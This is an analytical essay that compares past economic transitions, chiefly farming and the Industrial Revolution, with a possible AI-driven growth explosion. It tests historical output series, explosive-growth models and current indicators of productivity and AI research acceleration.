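All six of Muehlhauser's lines bend upward shortly after 1800, which he finds striking because they could have varied independently. But three of the early lines are flat or gently sloping because he lacked data, and De Long inferred the fourth from slow population growth. Real series would have fluctuated more. Among the Chinese lineages he cites, for example, life expectancy rose from 26 years in 1644–1739 to 32 in 1740–1839, a larger change than his line shows for the whole world over almost three thousand years. Several indicators are also linked, since richer people use more energy and are less often in extreme poverty.

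The size of the later rise is much less doubtful. By one estimate, life expectancy in Europe was between 20 and 35 years before death rates began to fall. Even if the whole world had moved from one end of that range to the other, the later rise would be more than twice as large. The income chart exaggerates the rise in income because De Long's preferred series includes his allowance for new goods, but even without that allowance, income rose eightfold, far more than at any earlier time in the series.

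A world chart of freedom from slavery might bend later than charts of the other measures, or more than once. About a tenth of England's people were slaves before the Norman Conquest of 1066, and slavery then gave way to serfdom there and in much of northern Europe. Slavery flourished in the Islamic world through the same centuries, and slavery within Africa reached its greatest extent in the 1850s and 1860s. Muehlhauser considered the share of people who were free a better measure of political freedom than democracy, but he gave up trying to estimate it. He also found no long series for happiness or for trust between people.

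Whether a transition counts as comparable in size to the Industrial Revolution depends heavily on when the Industrial Revolution is taken to end. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* (2019) used the same charts to explain how large a change Open Philanthropy had in mind. It grouped the "second and third industrial revolutions" with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and the world wars, as events much smaller than the transition that followed the first industrial revolution. However, most of the rise in his indicators came late. World life expectancy has more than doubled since 1900, so nearly all of the 36-year gain came in the twentieth century. In De Long's unadjusted series, income per person rose by 31 percent between 1800 and 1875 and more than sixfold between 1875 and 2000.

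Muehlhauser treats these gains as delayed effects of industrialisation, which took decades to spread and to improve ordinary lives, but he accepts that this causal assumption is "quite plausibly wrong". DeLong uses his technology index to separate out the period after 1870. On that division, the later period would have changed living conditions more than the classic Industrial Revolution did.

The test excludes farming because it began thousands of years before 1000 BCE. Muehlhauser calls farming perhaps the best contender for a comparable transition. His finding that nothing else compares therefore applies only to the last three thousand years.

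### Plagues, wars and the missing downward transition

Muehlhauser also looked for disasters that changed the course of history for the worse. He estimated what share of humanity died in the deadliest events that lasted three decades or less.

| Disaster | Years | World population lost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death | 1345–1353 | 9.7 |
| Genghis Khan's conquests | 1206–1227 | 9.5 |
| An Lushan Rebellion in China | 755–763 | 5.6 |
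| Xin dynasty in China | 9–24 | 5.3 |
| Fall of the Ming dynasty in China | 1635–1662 | 4.6 |
| Influenza pandemic | 1918–1919 | 3.3 |
| Second World War | 1939–1945 | 2.9 |
| Plague of Justinian | 541–544 | 2.7 |

He found no lasting bend in any of his indicators or in world population after these events. The population evidence is weak because the yearly figures he used are mostly interpolated between sparse estimates, which would hide a sudden fall. He argues that populations typically recovered within a few decades anyway, but England's did not return to its 1300 level until around 1630. It did still recover, and nothing suggests that the plague put the world on a permanently lower path.

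A disaster could also have prevented an improvement that was about to happen, which no chart would show. Muehlhauser doubts that the fall of the western Roman Empire did this. The ancient Greeks had a working steam engine and a geared astronomical calculator without coming close to industrialising, so other necessary conditions were probably missing. He is equally doubtful that the Black Death led to modern growth through the Renaissance and the Scientific Revolution, because each link in that chain is speculative.

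He guesses that he would start to worry seriously about a reversal of modern progress if a disaster killed 15 percent of humanity. The First World War and the influenza pandemic together killed about 4.1 percent without causing such a reversal. He got his figure by multiplying that share by four, "somewhat arbitrarily", and rounding down.

The death tolls are too uncertain to show how close humanity has come to that threshold. For the Black Death, he used 38 million deaths, the geometric mean of his lowest and highest plausible figures, 21 million and 68 million. That range is about 5 to 17.5 percent of the same world population figure. If the highest figure is right, humanity has already survived a loss above the threshold without a lasting reversal, though that was in a Malthusian economy, where survivors gained land.

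The three-decade limit also excludes the European conquest of the Americas, in which disease and violence killed people over centuries. Estimates of the population before Columbus vary so widely that Muehlhauser did not attempt a figure. For the peoples of the Americas, the conquest was a lasting change for the worse, even if it hardly appears in a world average.

### Doubling four times as fast as ever before

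A test based on how fast output doubles avoids the need to choose indicators of well-being. Paul Christiano proposed such a test to describe how quickly advanced AI might change the economy. He called the change slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the same rule to the past, counting an episode as a sudden acceleration if output doubled in *n* years and no earlier doubling had taken 4*n* years or less.

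AI Impacts found two cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BCE, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It had also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BCE, most likely without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years, though the records for that period are sparse. But a note from May 2020 on the same page warns that the spreadsheet behind it is temporarily wrong. The test is easy to repeat with the output figures published by De Long:

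1. Assume that output grew at a constant percentage rate between each pair of dates in his preferred series.
2. Pick a starting year for each candidate and find when output reached twice its level in that year.
3. Find the fastest doubling that was complete by the starting year.
4. Divide its length by the length of the new doubling. A ratio above 4 passes.

For the Industrial Revolution, the series implies output of 136.7 billion dollars in 1760, which doubled to 273.5 billion by 1831, 71 years later. The fastest earlier doubling, from 1556 to 1760, took 204 years, or 2.9 times as long.

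| Candidate | Starting year | Years to double | Fastest earlier doubling (years) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 10,000 BCE | 5,900 | 130,000 | 22 |
| First cities and states | 4000 BCE | 960 | 5,500 | 5.7 |
| Classical antiquity | 1000 BCE | 430 | 910 | 2.1 |
| After 1500 | 1500 | 230 | 430 | 1.9 |
| Industrial Revolution | 1760 | 71 | 204 | 2.9 |
| After 1870 | 1870 | 28 | 43 | 1.5 |

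The recalculation supports AI Impacts' conclusion despite the error in the spreadsheet. Only farming and the first cities meet the criteria. The Industrial Revolution fails because output had already been growing faster for two centuries, and no other starting year in the eighteenth century gives it a ratio above about 3. The same two candidates pass in both of De Long's alternative series. Without the allowance for new goods, the ratio for the Industrial Revolution drops to 2.1.

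Great plagues and wars reduce output, so they cannot meet the criteria themselves, but a recovery from one might. AI Impacts considered the three centuries after 1300, when output doubled although it had not done so in the previous 1,200 years. An earlier doubling disqualifies this case, and part of the growth only made up for a decline since 1100. De Long's figures are of little use for studying the plague itself, because they show output rising from 40.5 billion dollars in 1340 to 44.9 billion in 1400 despite the Black Death.

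The result for the first cities depends on a few population guesses. Kremer's estimates, which De Long used, rise from 5 million people in 5000 BCE to 7 million in 4000 BCE and 14 million in 3000 BCE. De Long mentions that one researcher, Blaxter, put the population around 5000 BCE about eight times higher than other authorities did. If about 40 million people were alive then, the surge came earlier, during the spread of farming, and the apparent doubling between 4000 and 3000 BCE may never have happened. Farming would then meet the criterion by an even wider margin. Other output data are unlikely to help check this, because Newberry found only two serious attempts to estimate world output over the long run, De Long's and the Maddison Project, and only De Long's extends back before the year 1.

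The choice of 4 as the threshold also affects which transitions qualify. At 2.5, the Industrial Revolution would qualify along with farming and the first cities, and at 2, classical antiquity would too.

Smooth acceleration provides a baseline for interpreting the ratios. On a hyperbola, each doubling is 2^*B* times as fast as the one before, so the ratio is always 2 if *B* is 1, and about 1.5 with Roodman's estimate of 0.55. A ratio above 4 would need a *B* above 2, which is higher than any serious estimate for population or output. The test therefore picks out accelerations too abrupt for the usual accelerating curves. An event that fails the test can still be large. The Industrial Revolution's ratio of 2.9 is below 4 but higher than those curves predict.

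### Change that lasts

Karnofsky's word "permanent" suggests a further criterion, that later history did not reverse the change. Farming meets it. People kept farming, and their numbers grew from about 4 million to 170 million by the year 1, even though farming left them shorter than the hunter-gatherers before them. In his additions for Equitable Growth, De Long also mentions damaged tooth enamel, iron deficiency and signs of severe infection among farming peoples, and notes that this record led the writer Jared Diamond to call farming humanity's worst mistake.

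Classical antiquity is a mixed case. The historian Willem Jongman considers the late Roman Republic and early Empire a rare example of real growth before industry, with population and income rising together. He also thinks no pre-industrial society averaged more than about three times subsistence income, whereas the world averaged about fifteen times subsistence in 2001 if Maddison's subsistence floor of 400 dollars is right. Skeletons from the Roman period show no clear gain in health or lifespan. In De Long's series, world output was about the same in 400 CE as in 1 CE.

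Wars may together have had a lasting effect that none had alone. Morris (2012) argues in *The Evolution of War* that over the past 15,000 years, the winners of wars absorbed the losers into larger societies, whose governments kept the peace and so made people richer. Some wars broke these societies up again, and across much of Eurasia between about 200 and 1400, the two effects roughly offset each other. If he is right, listing wars as separate disasters misses most of their effect.

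The table compares the candidates under all three standards.

| Candidate | Large change in living conditions | Abrupt acceleration (ratio above 4) | Lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | In population, but not in income or health | Yes | Yes |
| First cities and states | Too early for the six indicators | Yes, if Kremer's figures are right | Yes |
| Classical antiquity | No | No | Partly |
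| After 1500 | No | No | Yes, in who ruled and who survived |
| Industrial Revolution | Yes | No | Yes, so far |
| After 1870 | Yes, if counted separately | No | Yes, so far |
| Great plagues and wars | No | No | For some peoples, but not in world averages |

The Industrial Revolution is the standard example of a large change, but it fails the best-known test of speed. Farming does well on speed and permanence, but it counts as large only if population matters as much as living standards. The phrase "comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution" therefore combines two quite different precedents.

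### Whether output is the right measure

Daniel Kokotajlo, corresponding author on the AI Impacts page, later argued against using world output to judge such changes. He is most concerned with what he calls the point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to prevent a bad outcome. That point could come years before or after output speeds up.

Output can lag behind a technological change because firms have to reorganise before they benefit from a technology such as steam or electricity. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt note that output may even fall at first. Output can also miss a change because of how statisticians adjust for prices. Suppose people spend half their income on goods that become ten times cheaper, while other prices stay the same. The same basket then costs 55 percent as much, so a fixed income buys 82 percent more. If those goods become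 ten thousand times cheaper instead, the income still buys only about twice as much as before. This is a fair measure of consumption as long as people want the same mix of goods, but it barely reflects the difference in technical ability.

Gradual technical progress can also appear abruptly in output. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI could improve steadily for years while its share of the economy was too small to notice. A reply to the post calculates when such growth would count as sudden, assuming AI can replace human labour completely. If AI output tripled every year, total output would first double within a year as AI went from equalling human output to tripling it. Over the previous four years, AI would have grown from almost nothing to equal human output, and with some ordinary growth the total would already have more than doubled.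 The change would count as slow because this four-year doubling came first. If AI output grew tenfold each year, the first one-year doubling would start when AI produced only an eighth as much as humans. No four-year doubling would come before it, so the test would classify the change as sudden.

According to Kokotajlo, Christiano still expects output to accelerate before the point of no return, because developers could put new AI products to use within months. The two also differ over history. Kokotajlo points out that by 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, while world output still seemed to be on its old trend. In his view, it was unclear in the year 1000 which region would dominate the world, and by 1700 it was too late for other regions to do much about European dominance.

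Critics of this example reply that growth was already unusual by then. Britain's population grew by 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39 percent between 1500 and 1700. Even the lower rate, sustained from 5000 BCE to 1000 CE, would have multiplied the population more than 4,000-fold, whereas the usual estimates for the world imply about a 50-fold increase. Kokotajlo answers that world output had grown that fast in several earlier centuries, so an observer could have dismissed the growth before 1700 as recovery or chance. But the earlier surges he cites come from De Long's series, in which changes over a single century mean very little.

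The change appears sooner in national figures than in the world average. British income per person rose by 46 percent during the seventeenth century, by Broadberry and Fukao's estimates, while the world average rose by 6 percent. But Spain had conquered much of the Americas well before then, and Spain's population grew by only 0.13 percent a year between 1500 and 1700, hardly faster than in the previous five centuries.

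## Whether another transition could occur, and how it would show

In Kremer's account, growth accelerated because more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. That loop broke when richer parents began to have fewer children, around 1880 in the leading economies and in the 1960s for the world as a whole. The main argument that growth could accelerate again is that AI would restore the loop. Output would pay for machines that do the work of people, including research, and the resulting ideas would raise output further.

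Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, calls growth "explosive" if world output rises by more than 30 percent a year, which is about ten times the current rate and enough to double output every 2.6 years. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use the same threshold but compare each year's output with the highest of any earlier year, so that a rebound from a disaster does not count. Both studies examine what would happen if AI could do nearly everything that workers do.

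### When growth accelerates and when it does not

Erdil and Besiroglu's simplest model has two ingredients, productivity *A* and capital *K*:

output = *A* *K*^*β*

The exponent *β* is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1 percent. As long as people must run the machines, *β* is about 0.3. If machines can do everything that workers do, doubling the machines doubles output, and *β* is 1. Productivity depends on research, and ideas get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu use an American estimate that a 1 percent increase in research resources eventually raises productivity by only 0.32 percent.

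Suppose output rises by 1 percent for some reason.

1. If people invest a constant share of output, there is eventually 1 percent more capital and 1 percent more research.
2. The capital adds *β* percent to output, and the research adds 0.32 percent.
3. The next round therefore starts with a gain of *β* + 0.32 percent.

Growth accelerates if that sum is above 1, because each round is larger than the last. If the sum is below 1, the rounds shrink, and growth lasts only as long as the population keeps growing. The sum equals 1 when *β* is 0.68. The last column below shows long-run output growth if the population grows by 1 percent a year and people do the work machines cannot.

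| *β* | Gain in the next round (%) | Long-run growth of output (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 2.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 1.32 | keeps rising |

Even extensive automation would thus do little for growth until *β* approached the threshold. In the first three rows, growth would also stop if the population stopped growing. This is why Davidson expects growth to slow this century if AI does not replace workers.

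Growth could also become explosive without any new ideas, if artificial workers were cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu hold productivity constant and let the economy invest in both machines and artificial workers. Their result implies a steady growth rate of roughly

30% × *s* × (150,000 / *c*)^0.7

where *s* is the share of output invested and *c* is the cost in dollars of an AI system that does one person's work. With a fifth of output invested, growth is 6 percent a year if *c* is $150,000, 13 percent if it is $50,000 and 30 percent if it is $15,000.

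Their estimate of *c* is $15,000, based on the price of computing and a guess that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. If the brain performs ten times as many, *c* is $150,000 and the explosion no longer occurs. They expect cheaper hardware to close such a gap, since its price had been halving about every two and a half years. But the estimate leaves out the cost of robots and how much a rush to buy chips would raise their price.

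### What could hold growth back

Even if AI automates most work, the remaining tasks may limit total output. A hospital with perfect automated diagnosis still needs nurses if patients insist on human ones. How tight the limit is depends on the share of tasks that only people can do and on how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. The table gives Erdil and Besiroglu's estimates of how many times larger output becomes when all the other tasks are automated.

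| Share of tasks left to people | Elasticity about 0.7 | Elasticity about 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36,000 | 89 |
| 10% | 3,200 | 32 |
| 25% | 128 | 8 |

The multiples are large because all the workers move to the tasks that are not automated. They are upper limits, since the calculation assumes unlimited machine effort on every automated task. If AI supplied only nine times as much effort as people do now, output could rise at most tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computers at the time could run no more than 100 million artificial workers.

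An eightfold rise over eight years counts as explosive growth, at about 30 percent a year, but the same rise over thirty years is growth of only about 7 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think automation could take at most about 30 to 40 years once it begins to affect the economy, with most of the gain coming near the end, as the last bottlenecks disappear. That is plausible for tasks done at a computer, but for physical work it depends on robots, whose cost they list among their open questions. More than any other obstacle, the tasks that AI cannot yet do could keep growth well below 30 percent a year.

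The growing difficulty of finding ideas is a weaker objection, because the figure of 0.32 already allows for it. Physical limits are real but distant. Only about 1.5 percent of the earth's habitable land is built up, so output could grow roughly 67-fold before covering all of it, even if each unit of output still needed as much land as it does now. At 30 percent growth a year, that would take 16 years, which leaves room for a short period of explosive growth but not a long one.

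Governments might also restrict AI. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that they could do so for decades, and cite Britain's attempt to keep its industrial machines to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machines, but smugglers got both out, and Parliament eventually gave up. This shows how hard it is to stop a technology from spreading abroad, but it is weaker evidence about whether a country can restrain a technology at home, which Britain was not trying to do.

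AI companies are discussing limits that would deliberately slow the research part of the feedback. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that AI must not improve itself without human oversight. He is responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that each company stop at agreed levels of capability until it can understand and monitor its models well enough.

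The historical objection is that income per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2 percent a year for some 150 years, even as electricity, cars and computers spread. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that none of these technologies made it possible to produce labour through investment. Davidson adds that growth has risen above its previous range before, passing 0.3 percent a year around 1400 and 3 percent soon after 1900. The figure for 1400 rests on very poor data, but the later rise is well established, so a long period of steady growth does not rule out a change.

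Erdil and Besiroglu judge each of nine objections unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. But several could apply together, and nobody has tested the models in such conditions, so they put the chance of explosive growth at about 50 percent if AI can do nearly all work. Davidson put that conditional chance above one-third. He gave such AI more than a 30 percent chance of arriving in time, which made explosive growth this century at least 10 percent likely. If such AI is instead 90 percent likely this century, his one-third implies a 30 percent chance of explosive growth.

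### Nordhaus's tests with current figures

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed using ordinary statistics to look for signs of an approaching acceleration in growth. He defined the singularity as growth above 20 percent a year and worked out what should happen as the economy approaches it. As machines replace workers, the owners of the machines should receive a growing share of income. Computers and software should make up a growing share of the capital stock. Wages should also rise quickly, even as labour's share of income shrinks, provided machines are not perfect substitutes for people.

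Five of his seven tests were negative. The two positive ones pointed to a date about a century away. The table shows four of the tests repeated with later American figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (updated July 2026).

| Test | Nordhaus's finding | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|
| Faster productivity growth | No | Output per hour rose 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, against an average of 2.2% since 1947 |
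| Rising capital share | Yes, perhaps reaching 80% around 2100 | At most 47.3% of business output, the highest since 1947 |
| Rising share of information capital | Yes, but over a century from dominance | Software and research still gaining; computing equipment back at its share of the early 2000s |
| Faster wage growth | No | Real hourly pay rose 0.7% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 |

Productivity growth has risen, but not by enough to suggest a new era. Output per hour has grown by 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent over the previous twelve years. If output per hour fluctuates about as much as the productivity series Philippon studied, a rise of that size takes around nine years to detect, and fewer than seven have passed. Growth reached a yearly rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, but the official estimate for that quarter had been 3.6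 percent a month earlier, and Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, notes that the quarterly numbers are volatile.

Economists disagree about how much of the improvement is due to AI. According to Fortune (2026), Stephen Brown of Capital Economics told clients that AI was contributing a lot, because information and communication firms were producing more with fewer staff. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites an estimate that people used generative AI in only 5.7 percent of working hours in mid-2025. If it made those hours 30 percent more productive, the total productivity gain by then would be 1.7 percent. Use has grown since, so that figure is a poor guide to late 2026.

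Capital's share is the more interesting test because errors in measuring prices hardly affect it. At the pace Nordhaus used, 0.47 percentage points a year, it would rise from 47.3 to 80 percent by about 2096, so another decade of data barely changes his date. It would pass 68 percent, the dividing line in the simple model, around 2070. But part of the recent rise comes from customs duties, which go to neither workers nor owners. Haver Analytics removed such taxes from the figures up to early 2026 and concluded that the dramatic fall in labour's share many people expect from AI "hasn't happened yet".

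The Stanford lab compares each of twelve indicators with the range expected from its behaviour before 2020. It found strong evidence of transformation in two, mild evidence in four and no evidence either way in six. Overall, it found "no decisive evidence". The two indicators with strong evidence are capital's share and the share of software and research in business assets. Both were rising long before modern AI, and the lab's method counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence. Output, productivity and total energy use, which would have to change in any real transition, were all within their normal ranges.

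The lab also dropped one of Nordhaus's tests, a rising ratio of capital to output. If productivity keeps improving once machines do all the work, each machine produces more, so the ratio should eventually fall.

World growth is no faster than usual. The International Monetary Fund expects growth of 3.1 percent in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, but business output was only 2.6 percent higher than a year earlier.

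### The pace of AI research

Research on AI itself shows signs of acceleration. OpenAI published scores for 13 models released since 2022 on a test of how well they predict unseen computer code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the prediction error. The error fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

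Historians apply the same kind of break test to income. With so few data points, the bend could reflect a smooth curve or a rebound. The forum writer gw (2026) argues for a rebound in *gw's Shortform*. According to gw, OpenAI failed for two years to train larger base models, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated improvements at once. If so, progress should slow again once those improvements have all been applied. Kaplan points out that the measure also leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write programs.

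METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is closer to the feedback in the growth models, because it concerns whether AI is speeding up the work of making better AI. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the gain probably comes from AI's help with research. Outsiders cannot check this properly, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of that evidence has several plausible readings.

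The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length. AI agents were then too weak to have caused that doubling. Anthropic's doubling could be the same one-off gain, a year later. Another doubling at either company, without a new training method to explain it, would favour METR's account.

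These series are evidence about one link of the loop, from machines to ideas, and the ideas are mostly about AI. They do not measure income. For growth to accelerate, the gains must also reach the production of ordinary goods and services.

### Forecasts

The median forecast for general AI on the prediction site Metaculus moved from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 in April 2026, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026). The scenario *AI 2027*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has AI overtaking the best human researchers in 2027. Ege Erdil, co-author of the growth study, expects full automation to take considerably longer. Computer scientists in a large 2023 survey cited by O'Neill and colleagues also expected it to take longer, giving machines a 10 percent chance of outperforming people at all cognitive and physical tasks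 by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047.

Economists' growth forecasts are far lower. In the survey that Davidson used, economists forecast, on average, that world income per person would grow 2.1 percent a year up to 2100, and each gave growth below 5 percent at least a 90 percent chance. But the survey did not mention AI. O'Neill and colleagues find that more recent estimates range from a few percent of extra output over a decade to explosive growth. They say the estimates differ mostly because the low ones consider only the abilities of recent models, while the high ones assume general AI. In *Russell's Teapot*, Storm (2026) expects AI to do little for productivity and the investment boom to end as a result.

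The two groups are therefore partly answering different questions. An economist could expect general AI in the 2040s and slow growth until then, while someone who expects it in 2028 could think that bottlenecks will keep growth at 5 percent.

### What people saw during the Industrial Revolution

Nobody living through the Industrial Revolution had national accounts, and the figures would not have looked remarkable. British income per person was growing by less than half a percent a year, and real wages were not growing at all. Crafts and Mills now find that growth in total output sped up seventeen years before Malthus published his essay, yet the essay was consistent with the wages of his day. Engels was still complaining in 1845 that workers had gained little.

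Parliament banned the export of the machines, so people had evidently noticed them. The change was also visible in imports of raw cotton, which grew by nearly 6 percent a year between the 1750s and 1786, while the economy as a whole grew by about 1 percent. The break appeared first in one industry, then in total output around 1781, and in income per person only around 1822.

A new transition would probably show up in a similar order, beginning with the industries that make and use the new machines. Investment and electricity use should rise early, because firms have to build the machines before using them. Interest rates might also rise early, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more. Productivity and total output would follow. Wages could rise last, or fall if machines replaced people completely.

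The Stanford lab finds mild evidence of a transition in some of the early series: interest rates, electricity generation and the share of computing equipment. Each has other possible explanations. Interest rates also rise when governments borrow heavily or central banks fight inflation, and the share of computing equipment was last this high in the early 2000s, when no transition followed. An investment boom that ends in disappointment would look the same at this stage. Productivity outside the AI industry is the series that could distinguish such a boom from a transition. A lasting rise of one percentage point there would take about six years to detect, while growth of 30 percent would be obvious within a year.
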